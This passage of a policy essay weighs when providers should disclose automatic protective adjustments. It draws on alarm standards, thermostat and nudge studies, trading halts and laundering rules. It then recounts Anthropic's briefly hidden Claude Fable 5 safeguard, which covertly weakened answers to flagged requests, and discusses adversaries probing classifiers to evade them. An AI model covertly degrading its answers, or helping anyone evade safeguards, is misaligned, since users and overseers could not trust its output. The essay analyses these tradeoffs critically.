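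The limits depend on a narrow definition of an alarm. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) describes an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. A pump's routine dose change would not qualify. The IEC (2022) standard also covers how long an operator has to respond. An alarm is of little use if it goes off too late for the operator to prevent the consequence.

In all three documents, the most an operator can manage over the long run is an average of 12 new alarms an hour, or one every five minutes, according to the magazine Chemical Engineering. An insulin pump also makes a decision every five minutes, so a pump that announced each one would keep its wearer at a control-room operator's limit day and night. The San Francisco monitors averaged about 8 audible alarms an hour per bed, so a nurse with two such patients would be over the limit.

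An acceptable average can hide bursts of alarms that nobody could handle. IChemE's example of an "alarm flood" is more than ten alarms in ten minutes, with the flood lasting until the rate drops below five in ten minutes. According to Emerson, which sells control systems, typical targets are that fewer than 1 percent of ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms and that the ten most frequent alarms make up no more than about 5 percent of the total. Checking the second target would quickly have exposed the San Francisco patient's unsuitable heart-rate limit.

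Emerson also lists targets for alarm priority of about 80 percent low, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. Without a quota, people tend to mark too many alarms as urgent. In a university thesis, Hills analysed one company's alarms and found that high-priority alarms were on average five to six times as common as the standards allow.

These numbers come largely from the experience of the companies that helped write the documents, and they apply to people whose job is to watch a plant. Someone with a phone or a thermostat will tolerate far fewer alerts, so providers should set much lower limits for the public. They can still copy the method, which is to interrupt people only when they need to act, cap bursts as well as averages, and regularly fix the alarms that go off most.

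### Interruptions, displays and logs

Each extra message makes people less likely to read the others. Like the wish not to be bothered, this is a reason to avoid interrupting people about routine adjustments. Some people conclude that a provider should keep quiet about these adjustments altogether, but this is not a reason to do without a status display or a log.

A serious drawback of quiet notices is that people may not act on them. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested this in US neurology clinics. A statistical model flagged patients whose estimated risk of attempting suicide within 30 days was at least 2 percent. The software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up with an icon or the icon alone. Clinicians decided to assess the patient's risk in 42 percent of visits with the pop-up (121 of 289) and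 4 percent of visits with only the icon (12 of 307).

The gap was smaller for assessments that clinicians documented, at 22 percent against 4 percent. A year earlier, with neither prompt, the rate in the same clinics was 8 percent, so the icon may not have helped.

Clinicians paid attention to the pop-up whether or not the patient was in danger. The model's risk estimates averaged a little over 3 percent, which implies about 19 suicide attempts among the 561 patients. The researchers found no record of any in either group. The hospital's records may have missed some attempts, but the model may also have overestimated the risk. The trial therefore shows that interruptions change what clinicians do, but not that this prevented any harm.

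A provider should interrupt people when they need to act soon, and use something quieter when no harm will come if they don't look that day. For an insulin pump, that might mean:

| What happens | Suitable notice |
|---|---|
| The pump makes a routine change to the dose | Graph and log |
| The pump suspends insulin for much longer than usual overnight, and glucose stays safe | Summary in the morning |
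| The software briefly loses the sensor's readings | Change in the status display, with an alarm if it continues |
| Glucose is heading for a dangerous low even though the pump has suspended insulin | Alarm that includes what the pump has done |

Quiet notices also take some attention. Drew and colleagues counted silent text messages because nurses notice them and have to think about whether to respond. One such message meant that the heart signal was noisy. If the noise continued, the monitor could stop checking for dangerous rhythms, and it then sounded an alarm. A provider that moves a notice from an alarm to a display should likewise plan for an alarm if the problem gets worse.

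Summaries are useful because many adjustments matter only as a pattern. If a pump suspends insulin at three o'clock one morning, the wearer can safely sleep through it, but if this happens every night for two weeks, the settings may be wrong or the wearer's needs may have changed. Fourteen messages would mostly be a nuisance, and few people would find the pattern by scrolling through 4,032 log entries. One line in a weekly summary would be enough for the wearer to raise the pattern with their doctor.

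## Testing whether notice leads people to undo the protection

Some providers keep quiet about protective adjustments because they fear people will undo them. A household that learns its utility has raised the thermostat may turn it back down, and one that learns a day ahead may cool the house in advance. If many people react like this, notice defeats the purpose of the adjustment. A provider that makes this argument should have evidence for it. Smart thermostats are a good source because they record the changes that people and software make.

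### What a test has to measure

*Digital Dispatch and Demand Response during Grid Emergencies* (Anderson, Brewer and Ramadhani, 2025) models households during a power shortage, separating people who leave the thermostat alone from people who adjust it. The average effect of a programme is the share who leave the thermostat alone times the automatic shift, plus the share who adjust it times the shift they choose.

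Notice can change both parts. It makes people more likely to do something, since they can hardly react to a change they haven't noticed. It may also change what they do, because someone who knows that the grid is in trouble may decide to save even more power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a utility raises thermostats by 4°F:

| What households receive | Leave it alone | Return it to normal | Raise it to 6°F above normal | Average increase |
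|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 90% | 10% | 0% | 3.6°F |
| Bare notice | 80% | 20% | 0% | 3.2°F |
| Notice with a reason | 80% | 10% | 10% | 3.8°F |

The two notices lead the same number of people to adjust the thermostat, but one leads them to weaken the protection and the other to strengthen it. A test therefore has to record which way people moved the setting as well as how many moved it.

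The test also has to cover the hours before and after the adjustment, and include a count of the people who leave the programme. Some overrides are sensible. If a parent turns the cooling back on for a sick baby, the benefit to the household far outweighs the small loss to the grid.

### How a utility shifts a thermostat

Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, describe a programme in Sacramento with more than 30,000 participants. The utility can call up to 15 events a summer, each lasting up to four hours. An event goes roughly like this:

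1. The thermostat may cool the house a little more than usual beforehand.
2. When the event starts, the thermostat maker's software raises the target temperature. The house is now cooler than the target, so the air conditioner mostly stays off.
3. Heat seeps in until the house reaches the new target. The air conditioner starts again, though it uses less power than it would have at the old setting.
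4. When the event ends, the target drops back and the air conditioner works hard to cool the house. Engineers call this "snapback".

The savings are therefore largest in the first hour and shrink even if nobody touches the thermostat. Customers in Sacramento can always override the event, and each override shrinks the savings further. To keep total savings steady, the utility has tried starting the event at different times in different homes.

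These tests can be run without AI. The results should apply best to AI systems whose changes people can feel and easily reverse, and less well to those whose changes people can't detect on their own.

### An experiment in Ontario

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, studied a milder adjustment that runs on ordinary weekdays. Most households in Ontario pay more for electricity at certain times of day. In 2019 the thermostat company Ecobee introduced software that raises the target temperature by 1 to 4°F when power is expensive (11 a.m. to 5 p.m. in summer). Customers choose how aggressive the adjustment is, from 1 to 5.

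The researchers analysed 2,133 thermostats. Ecobee had used email and its phone app to invite 1,319 randomly chosen owners to sign up, and had sent the other 814 no invitation. About 80 percent of those invited enrolled, but many didn't know or didn't enter their electricity rate, so only 367 activated the feature that responds to prices.

The researchers compared everyone invited to activate the feature with everyone not invited, because people who choose to activate it may differ from those who don't. During expensive hours, the invitation raised the target temperature by an average of 0.398°F. It also raised the share of thermostats using the feature by about 24 percentage points over the study. If the invitation affected temperatures only by leading people to use the feature, then using it raised those people's target temperature by about 0.398 ÷ 0.24, or 1.7°F.

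By the same method, the feature cut cooling during expensive hours by 7.3 minutes an hour, or 88 percent of the 8.25 minutes an hour that air conditioners ran in the uninvited homes. The researchers measured discomfort as the gap between the actual and preferred temperature in hours when a sensor detected someone moving. Discomfort rose by only 0.20 to 0.25°F, almost entirely in the third of households that were usually home during the day.

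People seldom undid the change. Overrides occurred on about 5 percent of summer days, but that figure includes ordinary days before the experiment, when people were overriding their own schedules, so it doesn't measure resistance to the feature. The settings are better evidence. Only 76 of 1,151 enrolled households later turned the scale down to 1, which switches the feature off, and 72 percent ended on the setting they started with. When people did override, they cancelled roughly the whole temperature shift for that period.

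This is reassuring about people who know that a system makes an adjustment and have chosen its strength, since they left it running for savings of only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day. But Blonz and colleagues randomised an invitation, not notice. Everyone who used the feature had gone through several screens about it, so there were no uninformed users to compare them with. The experiment also didn't vary whether people got a message when the thermostat shifted.

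### What overrides cost the grid

Overrides matter more when a utility calls an event on a very hot day. *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior* (2022) examined 403 thermostats in a 2019 programme run by Southern California Edison. About 15 percent of participants left a typical event early, which alone halved the cooling savings. In the last hour, overrides pushed cooling demand above what it would have been with no participation, presumably because warm houses were all being cooled at once.

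The analysis also estimated how much the grid could rely on the programme, using a measure called effective load-carrying capability. This is roughly the extra demand a grid can serve because of a resource without becoming less reliable, as a percentage of the resource's nominal size. Overrides cut the programme's figure from 34 to 25 percent.

Overrides do much more harm in longer events. *Participant Overrides Can Halve the Reliability Value of Direct Load Control Programs* (Wildstein, Craig and Vaishnav, 2023) uses the same kind of modelling and shows little loss of reliability value for one-hour events, but a loss of up to 60 percent for events of three or four hours. A utility worried about overrides could therefore keep each household's event short and rotate among households, much as Sacramento does, before it considers hiding anything.

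These studies show that overrides can do real damage, but they don't show that notice causes them. People also override because they feel hot. In the Ontario data, movement in the house and the gap between actual and preferred temperature both rose quickly just before an override, which suggests that some people had come home to a warm room. A utility that stopped sending messages would still get those overrides, and some customers would call because they thought their thermostats were broken.

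How often people override an adjustment also depends on how much effort it takes. In a 2007 Pacific Gas and Electric programme, customers could leave an event only by calling a toll-free number or using a website, and they almost never did, according to Lang and Okwelum's *The Mitigating Effect of Strategic Behavior on the Net Benefits* (2014). By contrast, *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* reports that users of Ecobee thermostats overrode 35 percent of events. The programmes differed in other ways, so effort may not explain the whole gap. But when overriding is a nuisance, a low override rate doesn't show that people approve of the adjustment.

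A utility could also remove the override, as Xcel did in Colorado, angering its customers. Removing it may reduce participation, because people are more willing to join a programme when they can stop an event.

### Acting before the adjustment

Advance notice also lets people act before an adjustment begins. In *Understanding patterns of thermostat overrides after demand response events*, Tomat, Vellei and colleagues (2022) studied 1,509 events in homes with Ecobee thermostats, most of them in Canada. Customers knew about each event a day ahead. In 38.5 percent of cases, someone either interrupted the event or had set the temperature by hand beforehand, so that the thermostat didn't return to its schedule afterwards. A closer look at the events that went to many homes at once showed that most of these cases involved temperatures set beforehand.

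Tomat and colleagues interpret the earlier changes as preparation for the event. Some probably were, since these homes were about 0.2°C cooler than the others when the event began. But in the Ontario data, thermostats were already on a manual setting for about 20 minutes of every hour before the experiment started, so many of the changes may have been ordinary habit. We can't tell how many, because there was no group without advance notice to compare against.

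Lang and Okwelum found a similar pattern in electricity use. On event days in the 2007 programme, the 294 air conditioners they studied used 21 percent less power than expected during the event, and 14 percent more in the hours before and after it. The extra use cut the programme's financial and environmental benefits by over 40 percent. Snapback can explain a rise afterwards even if nobody knows about the event, but a rise beforehand is harder to explain unless people expected the event, perhaps because of the weather or a message.

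Cooling a house in advance uses more energy overall, but it can still help a grid that is short of power at 6 p.m., because the same grid may have plenty at 1 p.m. California's grid operator recommends it. Whether advance notice does harm depends on what the adjustment protects, which is a good reason to measure the risk itself as well as people's behaviour.

### California's heatwave

In September 2022 a heatwave brought California close to blackouts, and Anderson and colleagues used thermostat records to study how people responded. The grid operator issued a "Flex Alert" on each of the ten days from 31 August to 9 September. Each alert asked people to save power, usually between 4 and 9 p.m., for example by setting the thermostat to 78°F or higher. The operator spread the alerts through social media and websites, and sent direct messages only to people who had signed up.

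On 6 September, when the grid was most strained, the state sent an emergency message to 27 million phones. It asked people to cut nonessential power use until 9 p.m. if their health allowed, and explained that extreme heat was straining the grid and could cause power cuts.

The researchers compared 5,180 Californian households whose thermostats the utilities didn't control, and 3,274 that had joined automated programmes, with 3,706 households in neighbouring states. The figures below are changes in the target temperature during the evening peak:

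| | Before the phone message | After it |
|---|---|---|
| All Californian households | 0.04°F (could be chance) | 0.30°F |
| Extra change in automated homes during an event | 0.36°F | 1.07°F |

The routine appeals led households to raise their thermostats by only about 0.1°F on the first two days, and the effect was gone after the third. It may have faded because of something like alarm fatigue, or because the third day of the appeals, 2 September, came just before the Labor Day weekend, when more people were at home and perhaps less willing to be hot.

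After the phone message, people in automated homes also left the adjustment alone more often. During events, the share of their thermostats on a manual setting fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with an uncertain fall of 1.5 points before the message. If notice simply reminded people to take back control, this share should have risen.

The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to explain adjustments, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The message gave the reason for an emergency but didn't tell people that a utility had just changed their thermostat, so it wasn't an event notice in the sense used here. The state also chose to send it on the worst day, when the governor issued an order and people could see the news and feel the heat. One of the programmes credited customers $2 for each kilowatt-hour they saved, although that would explain the change only if the payments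 began to matter more after the message.

The jump from 0.36 to 1.07°F may also partly reflect differences in how long the events lasted. The automated events the grid operator called on three of the days before the message lasted 15 minutes, about three and a half hours, and an hour and forty minutes. On the three days from 6 September, they lasted between three and five hours. The researchers counted an hour as part of an event if the event filled at least 15 minutes of it, so the earlier average includes an hour in which thermostats may have shifted only briefly. Utilities may also have made bigger adjustments as the crisis got worse. In the hours with the largest responses, the figure rose from about 0.5 to 1.3°F, still a large increase but less than a tripling.

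Anderson and colleagues don't recommend sending such messages often, because people would presumably get used to them too. In this case, though, the response grew over the remaining three days. Target temperatures stayed about 0.4°F higher for almost two weeks after the emergency, perhaps because people forgot to change them back.

### Experiments that disclose a nudge

Researchers have tested disclosure more directly with nudges, especially defaults, the options people get if they don't choose. Defaults resemble protective adjustments because they work partly through inertia.

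In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document recording what medical care someone wants if they become too ill to decide. The form came with a default selected. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The defaults still influenced choices in both groups.

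Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) tested two kinds of disclosure in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* Participants in a laboratory could contribute money towards reducing carbon emissions and were shown a default amount. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others its purpose, and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly weakened its effect.

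Outside the laboratory, Kroese, Marchiori and de Ridder (2016) moved healthy snacks to the checkout in Dutch railway station shops. One shop put up a sign explaining why, and healthy snacks sold about as well there as in the shop without a sign. The comparison is weak because there was only one shop in each condition, but it counts against Bovens's remark that such techniques "work best in the dark".

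An effect that is "not significantly weaker" after disclosure may still be somewhat weaker. An experiment that is too small can miss a loss that would matter to a grid or a hospital, and small effects are common in this field. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies of nudges and found a small to medium average effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and argued that correcting for journals' preference for positive results almost eliminates that average effect. If researchers can't agree on the size of the original effect, it will be hard to say how much of it remains after disclosure.

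Another difference is that accepting the default on a hypothetical form causes no physical discomfort. A household in its third hour at 82°F has a reason to undo the adjustment, and a message can remind the occupants that they can. The nudge experiments are therefore better evidence about adjustments that people barely feel, such as a phone that holds its charge at 80 percent overnight.

### Published thresholds for trading halts

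Stock exchanges provide the best-known example of notice that may have backfired. Many have "circuit breakers", which stop trading when prices move too far so that people have time to think. Circuit breakers follow simple rules and don't use AI, and exchanges publish the exact thresholds.

Subrahmanyam explained in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) why announcing the threshold for a trading halt in advance could make matters worse. Suppose trading will stop if prices fall by 5 percent, and they have already fallen by 4. An investor who had planned to sell later may worry about being locked in and sell immediately. If enough investors do this, their sales push prices to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

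China introduced a stock market circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5 percent move in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 percent, and the loss reached 7 percent within minutes of trading resuming. The same thing happened on 7 January, when the market traded for only about a quarter of an hour in total. The authorities then suspended the rule.

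This looks like the magnet effect, especially because the two thresholds were so close together, but investors also had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency and weak economic news. The index also fell by about 5 percent on 11 January, after the circuit breaker was removed.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they neared their upper daily limit, with weaker evidence that they fell faster near the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction and then resumed trading. This difference makes sense, because investors have less reason to rush if they will be unable to trade normally for only a few minutes. In the United States, an industry working group reviewed the four market-wide halts of March 2020 and found no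 significant magnet effect.

Even where the effect is real, it comes from the halt and the notice together, and these studies don't compare it with the effect of a halt whose threshold was secret. A market also differs from a thermostat programme because an investor gains by selling before everyone else, while a household gains nothing by cooling its rooms before its neighbours. A provider should therefore worry most about publishing an exact threshold when people can gain by acting before the adjustment removes their chance. For example, if a bank announced the date it would cut credit limits, customers might borrow heavily the day before. The bank could still tell each customer when it made the cut.

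### A trial with three groups

No study above compares people who got a notice of each automatic adjustment with similar people who didn't. A utility could do this fairly cheaply. Every participant would get a standing notice on joining and would keep the same override in the same place. The utility would then randomly assign households to one of three groups:

1. **Silence.** The thermostat shifts without a message.
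2. **Bare notice.** A message says, "Your thermostat is set 3°F higher until 8 p.m."
3. **Notice with a reason.** The message adds, "The grid is short of power this evening."

Neither message should contain an override button, because the trial couldn't then separate the effect of knowing about the adjustment from the effect of having the button. A later trial could test the button. The messages should arrive as the event begins, so that people can't prepare for it. Testing advance notice would require a separate group.

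The trial should measure risk, overrides and understanding. Risk here means power use during the event and in the hours before and after it. The utility should also monitor indoor temperatures, because an event can cut power use and still overheat an elderly customer. For overrides, it should record their timing, size and direction, along with the number of people who leave the programme. To measure understanding, a short survey can ask people what changed, why, how to reverse it, and whether they thought the thermostat was broken. The silent group would learn about the adjustment from these questions, so the survey should wait until the end of the season.

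The trial should last a whole summer, since the appeals in California lost their effect within days and a message that works in June may not work by August. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data* (2022), which covers about 5,000 households, found that people who had overridden events before were more likely to do so again, so the utility should balance the groups by past overrides. The analysis should keep everyone in their original group, including people who never opened a message, because the effect of sending a notice depends partly on how many people read it.

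Small trials won't settle the question. Suppose 15 percent of the silent group override an event. The utility then needs about 900 households in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, and about 5,300 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 17 percent. Observing the same households over repeated events provides more data, but each extra observation adds less than one from a new household would, because the same people tend to override each time.

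Before the trial starts, the provider should decide how much protection it is willing to lose by notifying people, say a tenth of the power saved. It can then check whether the results rule out a bigger loss. Without a limit set in advance, a provider that prefers not to notify people can treat any loss as too much, while one that prefers notice can call a large but uncertain loss "not significant".

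If a notice without a reason weakens the protection and adding a reason restores it, the provider should include the reason. If both notices weaken it, the provider should use the survey to learn why people override. People who override because they think the thermostat is faulty need a better message. If they understand the situation and still override, the adjustment is probably too harsh or the payment too small. When the protection is for their own good, overriding it with that understanding is also evidence that they don't want it.

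A chatbot company could run a similar trial when it passes messages to a more cautious model. One group would see no label, another would see the model's name, and a third would see the name and a short reason. An override would mean switching back to the original model, where the company allows that, or rewording the message to avoid the switch. Measuring the risk would be harder, because serious harm is rare and a trial might need millions of conversations to detect a difference. The company would have to judge the safety of the replies instead, and stop the trial early if one group was clearly doing worse. It should also analyze people who are trying to defeat the safeguard separately, since they may use a notice very differently from everyone else.

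## Choosing what to disclose when notice could help someone evade a safeguard

If a household learns that a system has adjusted its thermostat, the worst it is likely to do is change the setting back. But a notice can help someone who is moving stolen money, or trying to get a chatbot's help with a weapon, evade the safeguard next time. Some providers therefore hide adjustments from these people, which usually means also hiding them from everyone the system flags by mistake.

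### What a notice gives away

The argument for silence goes roughly like this:

1. Some of the people a safeguard affects are trying to get past it.
2. They can try again, often cheaply and many times.
3. A notice tells them which attempts the safeguard detected, and a detailed notice tells them why.
4. So a visible safeguard is easier to evade, unless the provider makes it broader to compensate.

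Staying silent about how a safeguard works may spare some innocent people, because a safeguard that is easy to evade might have to be made broader, and a broader one catches more of them. This is a better argument for silence than the claim that customers would switch off a protection if they knew about it. The people whom evasion puts at risk are also usually outsiders who never agreed to that risk.

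Step 2 depends partly on the provider, which can charge for attempts, close accounts or check who its customers are. Step 3 fails if people can see the result anyway. For example, a thief whose stolen card is declined at the till knows something went wrong without being told.

### Fraud checks and tipping off

Banks use software, often based on machine learning, to detect unusual card payments. When the software flags a payment, the bank may block it and text the customer to ask whether they made it. The text goes to the phone number on file, so it normally reaches the customer and not the thief. The bank can disclose the block without revealing what made the payment look unusual.

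Deciding what to disclose is harder with money laundering because the suspect is the customer. Banks must report their suspicions to the authorities, and "tipping off" laws restrict what they can tell the customer, who could move the money or destroy records if warned. American law forbids a bank to tell anyone involved in a transaction that the bank has reported it. In Britain, bank staff who reveal a report can go to prison for up to two years if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. These laws apply whether a clerk or an AI system raised the suspicion.

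A report requires only suspicion, so some reports concern people who have done nothing wrong. A British bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money generally needs the National Crime Agency's consent to process it. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal can hold up the payment for another 31 days, which a court can extend by months. The bank may be able to tell the customer that the payment is delayed, but not that it has made a report. If the money came from selling a house, the customer could show that with one document, but the bank can't ask for it in a way that reveals the report.

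Suing the bank afterwards may not help. HSBC held up several transfers by Jayesh Shah and his wife in 2006 and 2007 because its staff suspected money laundering, and it wouldn't explain the delay. The couple put their losses at more than $300 million. The High Court in London rejected their claim in 2012, finding that the suspicion was genuine and that the bank was entitled to withhold its reasons.

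American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and the law makes that threshold public. Publishing it is less risky because arranging deposits to avoid the report is a crime. Legislatures also debated and passed these reporting rules, and the reports go to a public authority. A company that decides by itself to hide an adjustment has neither form of oversight unless it arranges for outside scrutiny.

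### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic released its AI model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to vetted partners because it feared people could misuse the model's abilities in biology and hacking. Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request. At launch, if a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation (using one model's output to train another), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and it told users whenever one happened.

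Anthropic treated frontier AI development differently, including work such as designing specialised chips or training systems for the most advanced language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original policy, under which the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by altering the request, steering the model's internal workings or making small changes to the model itself. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

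Anthropic worried about helping other developers build equally dangerous models without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe this risk was (*System Card*, 2026). Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban does little to stop a company willing to ignore it.

Anthropic had described the policy publicly, on page 13 of a 319-page document. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch announcement listed only the other categories and promised that users would be told whenever a fallback occurred. Someone who read only the announcement would have had no reason to suspect a hidden safeguard.

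Researchers and developers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It would now send flagged requests about frontier AI development to Opus 4.8, with a notice every time.

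Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained why it originally hid the safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target a hidden one more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). In a fuller copy of the statement, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic warned that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while the company improved the classifiers.

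Users had little time to try the new arrangement before 12 June, when the US government placed export controls on both models and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

These safeguards protect possible victims of an attack or of a reckless AI developer, and perhaps Anthropic's lead over its competitors, so they aren't paternalistic, while ChatGPT's safety routing is largely for the user's own good. A user's consent matters less when other people are at risk, and a weapons filter that anyone could override would be useless. But users can still reasonably ask to be told when a safeguard is applied to them, because the classifier may be wrong about them.

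### The arguments over hiding it

Some critics objected to the restriction itself, which a notice would not address. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering everyone else's. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected more to the concealment. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted that Anthropic had the right to use visible filters, however frustrating, but thought the hidden one looked like an attempt to protect its market position.

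A hidden safeguard also makes ordinary mistakes harder to diagnose. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) describes training a small AI model to rank results in his travel app. If Claude gave him bad advice about the model, he couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, his problem had no solution, or a hidden restriction had taken effect. Anthropic probably didn't intend to restrict work like his, but the policy gave him no clear way to check.

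Anthropic's figure of 0.03 percent doesn't show how many of the people affected were innocent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 requests in every million come from people doing what Anthropic wants to prevent. A classifier that catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in 5,000 of the rest would flag about 290 requests, or 0.03 percent of the total. About 200 of those flags would be wrong, so false positives would outnumber correct flags, as with the insulin-pump notices, even though they would be a tiny share of traffic.

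When a safeguard is hidden, the people it wrongly flags can't complain about the error. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that user reports had helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more precise, and that hiding a safeguard removes both those reports and much of the pressure to improve. A hidden safeguard could also grow in scope without anyone outside the company noticing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* shows how a visible error can be useful. The day after launch, its author asked Fable "What is protein?" and got a visible downgrade, which he could report to his readers. A day later, the question got a normal answer.

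Thezvi understands why Anthropic chose silence but thinks the choice was a serious mistake. If a safeguard affects 0.03 percent of requests and nobody can tell which, many more people than it affects will suspect it whenever they get an odd answer. He would accept ten times as many fallbacks if they were visible, since the user still gets an answer from a good model. This seems right when the fallback is Opus 4.8, though it would be less persuasive if the alternative were a refusal. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers some anecdotal support for his worry, reporting that friends of its author who work on AI safety hesitated to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard.

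He also says in Anthropic's defence that every AI company trains its models to hold back in ways users can't see. But training normally affects everyone who uses the model, so a reviewer who tests it gets much the same product as other customers. When a classifier weakens the answers to selected requests, a customer can unknowingly get a worse product than the one the reviewer tested.

It is also unclear how much the silence would have hindered a determined adversary. One commenter on the essay argued that a foreign government would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers, so the policy would mostly fool ordinary people. Another replied that someone who had never seen the full-strength answers would have no basis for comparison. Both arguments are plausible, and the second also applies to innocent users. A third commenter, who got a visible fallback while checking the mathematics in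 a machine-learning paper, said the work was good enough that they wouldn't have known without the notice.

The essay raises another awkward question for Anthropic. If hiding a safeguard makes it stronger, why not hide the ones for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could kill people? Anthropic may have thought that blocking almost all biology questions was acceptable, but that blocking almost all AI questions would disrupt too many customers' work. If so, it hid the AI safeguard to avoid inconveniencing customers, which is reasonable but a weaker justification than preventing a catastrophe.

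### The notice users get now

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the current system, which covers Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. After a fallback, users see a notice that the model has switched and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and they can edit the request or send it to another model. They can also report a mistake through a "Send feedback" option.

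The notice is especially useful because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and memory, so a user could trigger a fallback with text they never wrote or even saw. Developers who connect their own software to Claude get no automatic fallback unless they set one up. Without one, a flagged request fails, and the response includes the category of reason.

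Anthropic also discourages probing by charging for some requests that it blocks before Claude writes anything. It does this for biology, distillation and frontier AI development, the categories where it reports the fewest false positives. Charging makes repeated attempts more expensive without hiding anything, but innocent users who are blocked by mistake also have to pay. Anthropic could reduce this unfairness by refunding people whose complaints it upholds.

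The biology classifier shows how much a provider can improve a broad, visible safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent, with most of the improvement on everyday questions about health and education. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, so Fable remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

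Visibility may not have caused this improvement, since Anthropic had commercial reasons to fix the problem anyway. But in the meantime, biologists at least knew which model had answered them. Fable 5.1, released in September, also produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic still blocks some harmless requests deliberately, as a safety margin, and offers vetted users a version with looser safeguards.

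Anthropic has since extended the checks on frontier AI development to another model, Opus 5.5. It lists this change in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and promises a notice for every fallback. The critics had feared that a hidden safeguard would spread unnoticed, but people can see that this one has spread and can object.

### Options between full notice and silence

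The minimum disclosure should be the category a safeguard covers, without the threshold that triggers it. Someone planning a biological attack would already expect a chatbot to check for it, so naming the category reveals very little. But Ready's complaint shows that a category can be too vague to help innocent people. Examples of permitted work would have told him more than further examples of forbidden work.

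**Giving notice without detail** means telling people that an adjustment happened and how to challenge it, but not what triggered it. Anthropic's fallback notice comes close to this. The person can ask for a review without knowing which words caused the problem, though they must guess how to avoid it next time. An adversary still learns that the attempt failed, so the safeguard has to work despite that.

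Delaying the notice makes it harder for someone trying to evade a safeguard to tell which attempts worked. In the United States, the authorities must normally notify the target of a wiretap within 90 days of its end, and a judge can postpone the notice for good cause. An AI company could similarly send users a weekly count of the answers it weakened. But a programmer might already have put a weakened answer into a product by then, so delay is suitable only when the person affected can undo the damage. The company should also offer to redo the work for anyone it flagged by mistake.

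**Disclosing fully to an auditor** keeps the details from adversaries while letting someone independent check them. Anthropic already does some of this. It has promised designated US government partners early access to models and their safeguards, and government researchers tested Fable's cybersecurity safeguards in June. Anthropic says the researchers found them extraordinarily strong. An auditor of a hidden safeguard should look at a random sample of flagged requests to see how many were harmless, and check whether the safeguard's scope has grown. An audit doesn't tell individuals what happened to them, so the auditor should be able to require the company to notify people it has wronged.

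A provider can combine these options. For instance, it could publish the category, send delayed notices and give an auditor the threshold.

### Evidence and expiry dates

The more a provider hides, the better its evidence should be:

| What the provider withholds | Evidence it should have | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|
| The exact threshold | A plausible account of how people could exploit it | When the threshold changes |
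| The reason for a particular adjustment | Tests showing that the reason helps adversaries, and a review process that works without it | When the safeguard can withstand disclosure |
| Prompt notice | Tests showing that immediate notice helps adversaries much more than delayed notice | On a date fixed in advance |
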